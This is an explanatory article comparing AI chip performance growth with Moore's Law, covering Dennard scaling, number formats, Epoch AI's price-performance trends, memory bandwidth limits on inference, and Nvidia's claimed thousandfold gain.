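# AI hardware speed compared with Moore's Law, and why dedicated neural-network chips came late

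## Moore's Law and how the speed of an AI chip is measured

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. An AI chip is any processor used mainly to run neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first sold for playing video games. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, were designed for neural networks from the start.

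AI chips have a reputation for improving many times faster than Moore's Law. Whether they do depends on the measure: the speed of a single chip, speed per dollar, speed per watt, or the total computing power used for AI. Engineers had working chips designed for neural networks by about 1990, but such chips came into wide use only after 2013. Explaining both the rate of improvement and this delay requires some background on transistors, heat and the arithmetic inside a neural network.

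### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, when the magazine *Electronics* published his forecast, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Moore reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past some size the losses from defective chips exceed the savings. At any given time, therefore, one circuit size has the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that size was about 50 components, and it had been roughly doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 components by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

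The trend held for a decade, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analysed its causes to see whether it could continue. Yearly doubling from the single transistor of 1959 had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. Moore thought these layout improvements were nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

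People now use "Moore's Law" to mean the 1975 rate, as Intel's *Press Kit* does. It was a good forecast. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) reports that microprocessor transistor counts doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. The pace has since slowed. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that by 2018 Intel's processors had fallen short of the 1975 forecast by roughly 15-fold, which is nearly four doublings, or about eight years at the forecast rate.

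Neither of Moore's forecasts gives a growth rate for speed. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said computing performance doubles every 18 months, which is the popular version of his law. That version goes back to David House, an Intel executive. Extra transistors did nonetheless bring extra speed at about that rate for a long time. By Koomey and colleagues' figures, the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009.

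### Dennard scaling, and what its failure changed

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and several colleagues worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks and its voltage shrinks in proportion. Suppose a new generation of manufacturing reduces every dimension, and the voltage, to 0.7 of its former value. The area of a transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance, which determines how much charge each switching has to move, falls to 0.7. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor spends on switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, and

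0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of transistors used half the power on half the area, so heat per square millimetre did not change. A chip could therefore have twice the transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, for the same electricity, which gave it 2.8 times the switching capacity. If a generation takes two years, capacity doubles about every 16 months, which is close to House's figure. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that Dennard scaling also kept Moore's Law going, because a chip that keeps gaining transistors will eventually melt if each one gives off as much heat as before.

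Industry followed the recipe only loosely. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations and began to lower it only in the mid-1990s. Designers also doubled the clock frequency each generation instead of raising it by the factor of 1.4 that scaling alone would have given. Power per unit of area rose 30-fold over the period, so the chips were already hot when the recipe stopped working.

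It stopped because designers could not keep lowering the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. Once designers could lower the threshold no further, cutting the supply voltage made the transistors slower. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards.

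With the voltage fixed, capacitance × voltage² × frequency changes by a factor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor therefore uses about as much power as before on half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles in one generation. Even if designers keep the clock speed the same, heat per square millimetre rises by about 40%.

Accounts differ on the date, partly because the decline was gradual. Horowitz and colleagues looked at supply voltage, which points to the early 2000s. Hennessy and Patterson looked at power per square millimetre and say the rule slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. The date usually given is around 2005, roughly when clock frequencies stopped climbing.

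The change is visible in energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey reanalyzed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that after 2000 the doubling time for machines at full load had lengthened to 2.6 years.

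Transistors went on getting smaller and cheaper after that, but making them all switch faster would have used too much power. Designers turned to parallel units and specialized circuits. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for less energy, and a circuit built for one task avoids much of the overhead of a general one. Horowitz and colleagues recommended both methods in 2005, without mentioning neural networks. Under Amdahl's Law, the part of a program that has to run step by step limits the gain from extra processors. In an example from Hennessy and Patterson, a program that is sequential for 1% of the time runs only about 35 times faster on 64 processor cores. Many ordinary programs are far more sequential than that, but most of the work in a neural network can be done in parallel.

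### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of one artificial neuron as

y_j = f( Σ_i W_ij × x_i + b ).

The x_i are the neuron's inputs, and the W_ij are its weights, the adjustable numbers learned during training. b is a constant, and f is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Nearly all the computation is in the sum. For each input, the processor multiplies the input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million of these steps. Its weights form a matrix, so running the layer on a batch of examples amounts to multiplying two matrices.

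*DSLOT-NN* (2023), a paper on an experimental accelerator, attributes 99% of the computation in convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, to multiply-accumulates. ResNet, a well-known 152-layer convolutional network, needs 11.3 billion of them per image but has only 60 million weights. Each weight is therefore used almost 190 times on average, because a convolution slides the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Matrix multiplication dominates just as heavily in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The outputs of a layer do not depend on one another, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work on them at once. A chip that does little besides multiply and add in bulk therefore suits this work very well.

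Networks need this arithmetic in two situations. Inference is running a finished network: numbers go in at one end and an answer comes out at the other. Training is finding the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error (the loss, L), and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w − α × ∂L/∂w,

where α sets the size of the step. To get all those derivatives it works backwards through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. For each layer this takes two further matrix multiplications, one for the error with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the error with respect to its weights. A training step therefore costs about three times the arithmetic of inference on the same example, and training repeats it over an enormous number of examples. It makes other demands too. Sze and colleagues note that the machine has to keep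 every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them, which takes memory, and that the small corrections generally call for more precise numbers than inference does.

### Operations per second

The usual unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation per second. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition, so strictly it counts as two operations, as *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. Writers sometimes count it as one, and this is often the only reason two sources differ by a factor of two.

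The speed on a chip's specification sheet is its peak performance, which is the number of multiply-accumulate units times the clock frequency times two. A chip with 50,000 units running at one billion cycles per second has a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s.

That figure means little without the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16, and FP4 uses only four, enough for 16 distinct values. INT8 stores whole numbers in eight bits, so makers quote its speed in operations per second rather than floating-point operations per second. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, and a number half as long takes half as much memory and half as long to fetch. A maker can therefore raise the peak considerably by moving to a shorter format. If one chip performs 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its successor performs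 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, the headline speed has doubled. But multiplying each peak by the bits per number gives 1,600 trillion bit-operations per second for both chips. The doubling is still useful for any network that tolerates 8-bit numbers, but it comes from the shorter format as well as from changes to the chip.

A chip often runs below its peak speed because its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can bring in from its main memory, is too low to keep its arithmetic units busy. How much this slows a program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs on each piece of data it fetches. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes two billion operations on three million numbers, counting the result, or about 670 operations per number. Adding the same matrices takes a third of an operation per number. If the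 chip with a peak of 100 trillion operations per second has a memory that delivers a trillion bytes per second, it receives 500 billion 16-bit numbers per second and needs 200 operations per number to stay busy. The multiplication has more than enough operations per number, but the addition would run at about one six-hundredth of the peak speed.

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured this effect while training BERT, a language model of the time, on Nvidia's V100 GPUs. In one of its layers, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2%, mostly rescaling and adding, took the remaining 39% because the chip spent that time moving data. A GPU with infinitely fast matrix multiplication and the same memory would therefore have run the layer only about 2.6 times faster. Even a carefully tuned training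 system of that period was reported to reach just 30% of peak speed. Software can recover part of the loss by moving less data, which is how Ivanov and colleagues made the layer 1.3 times as fast on the same hardware. The percentages are from 2020, but whenever peak arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, programs speed up by less than the specification sheet suggests.

### Growth rates and what "times faster" means

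Some authors give growth per year and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles after T years when g^T = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln g.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 times | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 1.41 times | 2 years | 32 times |
| 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 54 times |
| 1.56 times | 1.57 years | 83 times |
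| 2 times | 1 year | about 1,000 times |

Moore's Law is the 1.41 row. Koomey's findings on energy efficiency are the 1.56 row, for 1946 to 2009, and the 1.31 row, for the years after 2000. Small differences in the first column become large ones in the last. For example, 1.49 is close to 1.41, but after ten years it produces a total 1.7 times as large.

The table also shows why "many times faster than Moore's Law" is ambiguous. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, advertises a roughly thousandfold gain in ten years for its own chips. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) reports that ordinary microprocessors took twenty years to improve that much. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, and Moore's Law gives five in a decade, so Nvidia's chips are improving twice as fast. But they end the decade 1,000 times better, where Moore's Law would have made them 32 times better,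 and someone who compares the end points will call that 31 times. Both numbers are correct. The first stays at two however long the trends last, while the second is less than six after five years and close to a thousand after twenty, so the second is meaningless unless the period is stated.

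## How fast AI chips have improved, by measure

Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years describes the best chips of one company, each running the number format that suits it best. Across many makers, chips have improved more slowly. On a fixed number format, AI chips have gained speed at about the pace of Moore's Law or slightly below it. Performance per dollar has recently grown a little faster, while memory bandwidth has taken about twice as long to double. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, their prices and sales.

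### The 2023 study of 47 chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips from 2010 onwards that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments. Epoch took the figures from the makers' specification sheets and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. The 90% intervals below come from redrawing the sample of chips at random 1,000 times, and they show how much each trend depends on which chips were included.

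| Measure | Chips with data | Doubling time (90% interval) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP32 | 45 | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 20 times |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 33 | 2.1 years (1.6–2.9) | 27 times |
| FP32 speed per watt | 43 | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | 10 times |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 years (3–6) | 6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 years (3–5) | 6 times |
| Moore's Law, for comparison | | 2 years | 32 times |

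On the central estimates, all five measures grew more slowly than Moore's Law, though the interval for speed per dollar includes the Moore's Law rate. The chips' speed grew faster than their transistor count, which doubled every 2.9 years (2.5 to 3.3).

Epoch ran the same analysis on 1,948 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021, most of which nobody used for AI research. Their FP32 speed also doubled every 2.3 years. The AI chips were faster than the typical GPU at any given date, but they did not improve any faster.

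The dollar figures are the least certain. Where a chip had a launch price, Epoch adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. Google only rented out its Tensor Processing Units, so Epoch started from their cloud rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit. Large buyers negotiate privately and pay different prices. The power figures are less uncertain but still approximate, because Epoch used thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove, rather than measured electricity use.

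In a later Epoch analysis, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that speed on 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year, doubling in the same time as FP32 speed. The Epoch AI database behind these trends has since grown to more than 180 chips.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates that speed per watt doubles every two years. This matches the pace of Moore's Law and is faster than the 2.6 years Koomey found for computers in general after 2000. The estimate differs from the three years in the table partly because Rahman tracked the leading GPUs and TPUs, while the 2023 study fitted a line through all the chips. Speed per watt also depends on number format. The best chip in the 2023 study reached 0.3 trillion FP32 operations per second per watt. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100,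 its main AI chip from 2022 until late 2024, reaches 1.4 trillion, and Meta's MTIA chip reaches 2.1 trillion.

### Whether FP32 is the right yardstick

Some older estimates found much slower improvement in price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Grace (2017), published by the AI research group AI Impacts, compared the theoretical GPU speeds listed on Wikipedia with results from the company Passmark's own benchmark. For a couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, but in both sources this now seemed to take about twelve years. The equivalent doubling time for price-performance rose from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace called the result tentative because the records conflicted and resolving one error usually exposed several more.

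Asya Bergal followed this up for AI Impacts in 2019 with separate estimates for different number formats. According to Epoch AI's summary in a study of GPU prices, GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 and every 3.0 years in FP16. It doubled every 1.8 years in FP16 with multiplication and addition fused into one operation, the form neural networks mostly need. Over a decade, the slowest rate gives about 5 times as much computing per dollar and the fastest gives 47 times, though both cover roughly the same years.

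Epoch disagreed with both ends of this range. In its sample of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021, FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. That rules out 4.4 years for the typical GPU. Epoch objected that the 1.8-year figure rested on nine data points, each the best value available at its date. For the 91 GPUs with both a price and an FP16 speed, Epoch found a doubling time of 2.3 years and concluded that the format makes little difference to the rate of growth. The interval on that estimate runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years, however, so the sample was too small to rule out either of AI Impacts' 16-bit figures.

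The estimated doubling time also depends on which chips are included. When Epoch kept only the best-value GPU of each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years. When it kept only the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers had used, the time shortened to 2.07 years. Epoch suspected that the shorter time partly reflected laboratories buying higher-end chips as their budgets grew, which would look like faster technical progress in a sample of the chips they bought. It preferred an estimate of 2.5 years for the hardware itself. The 2023 study of 47 chips used a similar selection method, so its result may have the same bias.

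The main objection to FP32 as a measure is that hardly anyone needs a modern AI chip for it. Since 2017 Nvidia has built its data-centre GPUs with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices as a single operation and work mostly on short number formats. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with FP32 on the same chip, tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in 4-bit integers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so a researcher who moved a network from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores on the same chip gained about as much speed as seven years of FP32 progress would have brought. On the H100 the gains are larger, about 15 times in FP16 and 30 times in INT8.

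Changing the number format can even reverse the ranking of two chips. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best FP32 speed per dollar of any GPU. Nvidia's RTX 4090, also a gaming card, delivered about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, so anyone who chose between them for neural networks using FP32 figures would have picked the wrong card.

FP32 still has something to recommend it. The record goes back to 2006 in a consistent form, and a fixed format cannot flatter a maker who has merely shortened the numbers. Bit-operations per second, which multiply each peak speed by the number of bits, are an attempt to keep that protection without ignoring the tensor cores. The H100 shows how they behave:

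| H100 format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Trillion bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 66 | about 2,100 |
| FP16 on tensor cores | 990 | 15,840 |
| INT8 on tensor cores | 1,980 | 15,840 |

Only the move from ordinary FP32 circuits to tensor cores makes the silicon do more arithmetic, raising bit-operations 7.5-fold.

### What a dollar has bought since 2023

In its most recent estimate of price-performance, Epoch AI counts in bit-operations and weights each chip by how much money buyers spent on it. For each quarter it calculates

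performance per dollar = Σ (performance_i × units_i) / Σ (price_i × units_i),

where i runs over 24 kinds of chip and units_i is the number sold in that quarter. The numerator is all the computing speed sold and the denominator is all the money paid. If buyers spend $3 billion on a chip that delivers 1 unit of speed per dollar and $1 billion on a chip that delivers 2, the average is 1.25. The 2023 study gave every chip model equal weight, whether it sold in the thousands or the millions. Here the average can rise without any new chip appearing, simply because buyers move to a better one.

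In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. A trend line fitted through the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

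A few quarters from Epoch's data show that the growth was far from steady. Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100, appears in these figures mainly as the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024, second | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024, fourth | 20% | 1.29 |
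| 2025, second | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025, fourth | 79% | 2.32 |

Until the middle of 2024 the average grew by only about 6% a year. By the end of 2023 buyers were spending 86% of their money on the H100 and its close relative the H200, and Nvidia had no better chip on sale. The H100 had also been only a modest improvement in performance per dollar, offering about 27% more in early 2023 than its 2020 predecessor, the A100, on Epoch's figures. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which counted the total cost of owning the machines, called the improvement over the A100 poor and blamed the steep rise in price.

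The H20, a chip made for customers in China, also held the average down. Nvidia reduced the chip's computing speed to comply with American export rules, and it delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. In early 2025 it still accounted for a tenth of all spending.

Blackwell's GB200 then gave almost twice the performance per dollar that the H100 did at the time, and the GB300 gave even more. As these chips took over, average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. It had almost levelled off by the end of 2025, when four-fifths of spending was already going to Blackwell and few buyers were left to switch.

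The data cover only three years and one change of chip generation, too little to estimate a growth rate reliably. Performance per dollar rose 2.5 times in the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the average barely changed for six quarters and then climbed quickly. Moore's Law corresponds to 41% a year, which is close to that 40% and within Epoch's interval. AI chips may therefore have outpaced Moore's Law per dollar since 2023, or only matched it.

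The prices are also uncertain. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch estimated a typical price for each from reported deals, order values and executives' remarks. Only the H100's price changes over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, Epoch used what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. This has little effect on the average, because the two such models that Epoch lists separately, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, made up only about 5% of spending at the end of 2025. The prices cover the chip or its module, but not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity.

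### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison is less sensitive to the timing of one generation. Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016 and began selling the GB300 in 2025. In 2025 dollars, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, in bit-operations per second, which works out at about 37 times the performance per dollar. Nine years of Moore's Law give

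2^(9/2) ≈ 23 times.

Performance per chip has improved nearly nine times as much as Moore's Law would predict, doubling about every 1.2 years. Performance per dollar has improved 1.6 times as much as predicted, doubling every 1.7 years, the same rate as in Epoch's quarterly series. Part of the 200-fold gain per chip comes from chips becoming larger and more expensive. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors doubles at little extra cost, so performance per dollar is the fairer comparison.

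The factor of 200 is also far above Rahman's trend of 36% a year, which gives only a factor of 16 over nine years. That trend leaves out the extra speed from tensor cores, which the GB300 has and the P100 lacked. The gap between the two chips is even wider in plain operations per second, because the P100 reaches its peak speed on 16-bit numbers and the GB300 on 4-bit numbers.

The comparison with Moore's Law depends heavily on the starting year. By Epoch's quarterly figures, the GB300 has about four times the performance per dollar of the A100, which came out in 2020. Moore's Law gives 5.7 times in five years, so Nvidia's flagships have fallen behind it since the A100. For performance per dollar to have risen 37 times over the whole period, it must have risen about ninefold in the four years between the P100 and the A100. Nearly all of the lead over Moore's Law per dollar dates from those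 years, when tensor cores were new.

### Why memory bandwidth caps the speed a user gets

The figures so far measure peak arithmetic speed, which few programs reach. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training usually runs at 20% to 70% of peak, and generating text for a single user can fall below 1%. This happens because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. At the rates in the 2023 table, FP32 speed grows 20 times in ten years and memory bandwidth about 6 times, so a program has to perform about 3.6 times as many operations on each byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

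A language model runs into it whenever it writes. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token requires a pass through all of the model's weights. Take a model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes, and run it on one H100 for one user. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits, and according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* the memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading the weights for one token takes

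70 gigabytes / 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 21 milliseconds.

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all. At the H100's INT8 peak they take

140 billion / 1,980 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data from memory, and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make the chip almost twice as fast, while even infinitely fast arithmetic would make no practical difference.

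A model can process all the tokens in a user's prompt at once, so the chip has to fetch the weights only once. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, fetching the weights takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 71. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that arithmetic speed largely determines how long the user waits for the first word, while memory bandwidth determines how fast the rest follows.

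Operators use much of the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. In the example, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at about 295 simultaneous users. But the chip must also store intermediate results for every conversation, and only 10 gigabytes of memory are free. Split among 295 users, that is 34 megabytes per user, enough for a couple of hundred tokens in a typical model of this size. Real conversations are much longer, so memory runs out well before the arithmetic units are fully used.

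Spreading the model over several chips gives it more memory and bandwidth. With eight H100s, each has to read only an eighth of the weights, which cuts the reading time to under 3 milliseconds. But the chips must then exchange results at every layer, over links that carry at most 900 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of the speed of the H100's own memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modeled this trade-off mathematically, including limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay. For a given cost per token, the mathematical model searches for the way of dividing the work that gives a single user the fastest output. Larger batches lower the cost per token because more users share each reading of the weights, but they make each user wait longer.

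Bandwidth has recently grown faster than the 2023 study's rate of doubling every four years. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, lists 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and 8 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. In the example above, the time per token falls from 21 milliseconds on the H100 to 15 on the H200 and 9 on the B200. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, so the first of these gains does not appear in trends based on operations per second. Memory kept up with arithmetic in the one generation from the H100 to the B200, as bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4 and bit-operations per second by a factor of about 2.3.

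It did not close the gap, though, and the gap now matters more because of how people use the models. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) points to reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models produce many tokens for each prompt, one at a time, in the stage where memory limits speed. The three Harvard researchers propose a different kind of processor for this work, built around memory bandwidth.

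Peak arithmetic speed is a poor predictor of how chips perform in use. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, which compares the two chips at three output speeds per user, each GB300 produces 12 to 19 times as many tokens per second as an H200. Each of its tokens costs a sixth to a tenth as much. Epoch's price-performance figures, which rate the H200 the same as the H100, would suggest an improvement of only about 2.3 times. The GB300 has more memory and bandwidth than the H200. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot, and 4-bit weights take half as long to fetch as 8-bit ones. Fast links connect it to the other chips in a 72-chip rack.

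Memory capacity can matter even between two chips of the same generation. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the GB300 and GB200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model with 1.6 trillion weights. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed and costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so arithmetic speed alone would imply 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The measured advantage reached 2.31 times at the output speed where the GB300 did best, and was smaller at other speeds. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which let operators divide the model among the chips in a more efficient way that did not fit on the GB200.

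Epoch's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times over the same period. Much of the growth in both came from the number of chips sold, but the ratio between them means that each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

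Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, shows a similar split between arithmetic-heavy training and memory-heavy inference. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's results on MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks. The new system delivered up to twice the performance in training, and in agentic inference it processed more than ten times as much per watt as the generation before.

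## Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain per chip came from

The thousandfold gain that Nvidia advertises is one version of Huang's law, journalists' name for a claim by Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive. The versions cover different periods and measure different things, but all imply that performance doubles about once a year. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken the gain down by source and attributes only a small part of it to better manufacturing.

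### How the claim grew

At an Nvidia conference in 2018, Huang said that the company's GPUs had made simulations of molecules run 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's Law gave a tenfold gain. "There's a new law going on," he said. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the history of computer chips, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* soon named it Huang's law, and a *Wall Street Journal* column by Christopher Mims spread the name in 2020. Huang's tenfold figure comes from the popular version of Moore's Law, with a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years gives only 5.7 times in five years, which would have made his comparison more favorable to the GPUs.

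Huang's figure of 25 times was the speedup of a scientific program, which depends on software as well as on the chip. Dally's later figures compare the peak speeds of single chips running a trained neural network. He told Mims that this speed rose 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020, and *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) shows the chart behind that figure. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) adds the H100 to the chart, which brings the gain to 1,000 times in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which brings it to 5,000 times in twelve years. Dally repeated that last figure in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026).

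TechSpot reports that Huang said in January 2025 that "our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law" and that Nvidia's AI chips were 1,000 times better than those of a decade earlier. He used "systems" to mean chips together with their racks, software and algorithms, which can be made faster in more ways than chips alone.

Dally's chart has eight chips on it:

| Chip | Year | Peak, trillion operations per second | Number format | Gain over the chip before |
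|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7 times |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 3.1 times |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16, tensor cores | 5.9 times |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8, tensor cores | 2.1 times |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, with sparsity | 4.8 times |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8 or INT8, with sparsity | 3.2 times |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4, with sparsity | 5 times |

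Dally labelled the vertical axis in trillions of 8-bit integer operations, but only three of the eight chips' figures are for 8-bit numbers. The figures for the earlier chips are for longer numbers, and the B200's is for shorter ones. Sparsity, a way of skipping multiplications by zero, doubles the figures for the last three chips.

### Dally's breakdown

| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2022 | 2012 to 2024 |
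|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies sold as one chip | | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in the 2026 lecture. The other four factors multiply to 384, so a total of 5,000 implies a factor of about 13 for instructions. His 2024 slides listed 12.5, which makes the total 4,800.

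Because the factors multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings. By Dally's count, of the ten doublings in a thousandfold gain, four came from shorter numbers, 3.6 from instructions, 1.3 from manufacturing and one from sparsity. Moore's Law would have given five doublings from manufacturing.

### Shorter numbers

A chip multiplies numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 one-bit products, two 16-bit numbers need 256, and two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. Halving the length of the numbers therefore cuts the work of multiplying them to a quarter. (In a floating-point format, the exponents only have to be added, so the rule applies to the remaining digits.) Dally counts a factor of four for the move from 32 bits to 16 and another four for the move to 8, for a total factor of 16.

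Estimates on his slides for an old 45-nanometre process roughly support the first of these steps. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the 16-bit versions use 1.5, or about a third. The 16-bit circuits take up a quarter of the area, so four times as many fit in the same space.

On any one chip, however, halving the length of the numbers only doubles the peak speed. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the B200 is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. A likely reason is that the wires and memories inside the chip carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so only twice as many numbers reach the arithmetic units. In the 2026 lecture, Dally described the step from 8 bits to 4 as "almost 4x", which would bring the total for number formats close to 64, but he then gave the total as 32,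 which counts that step as a doubling.

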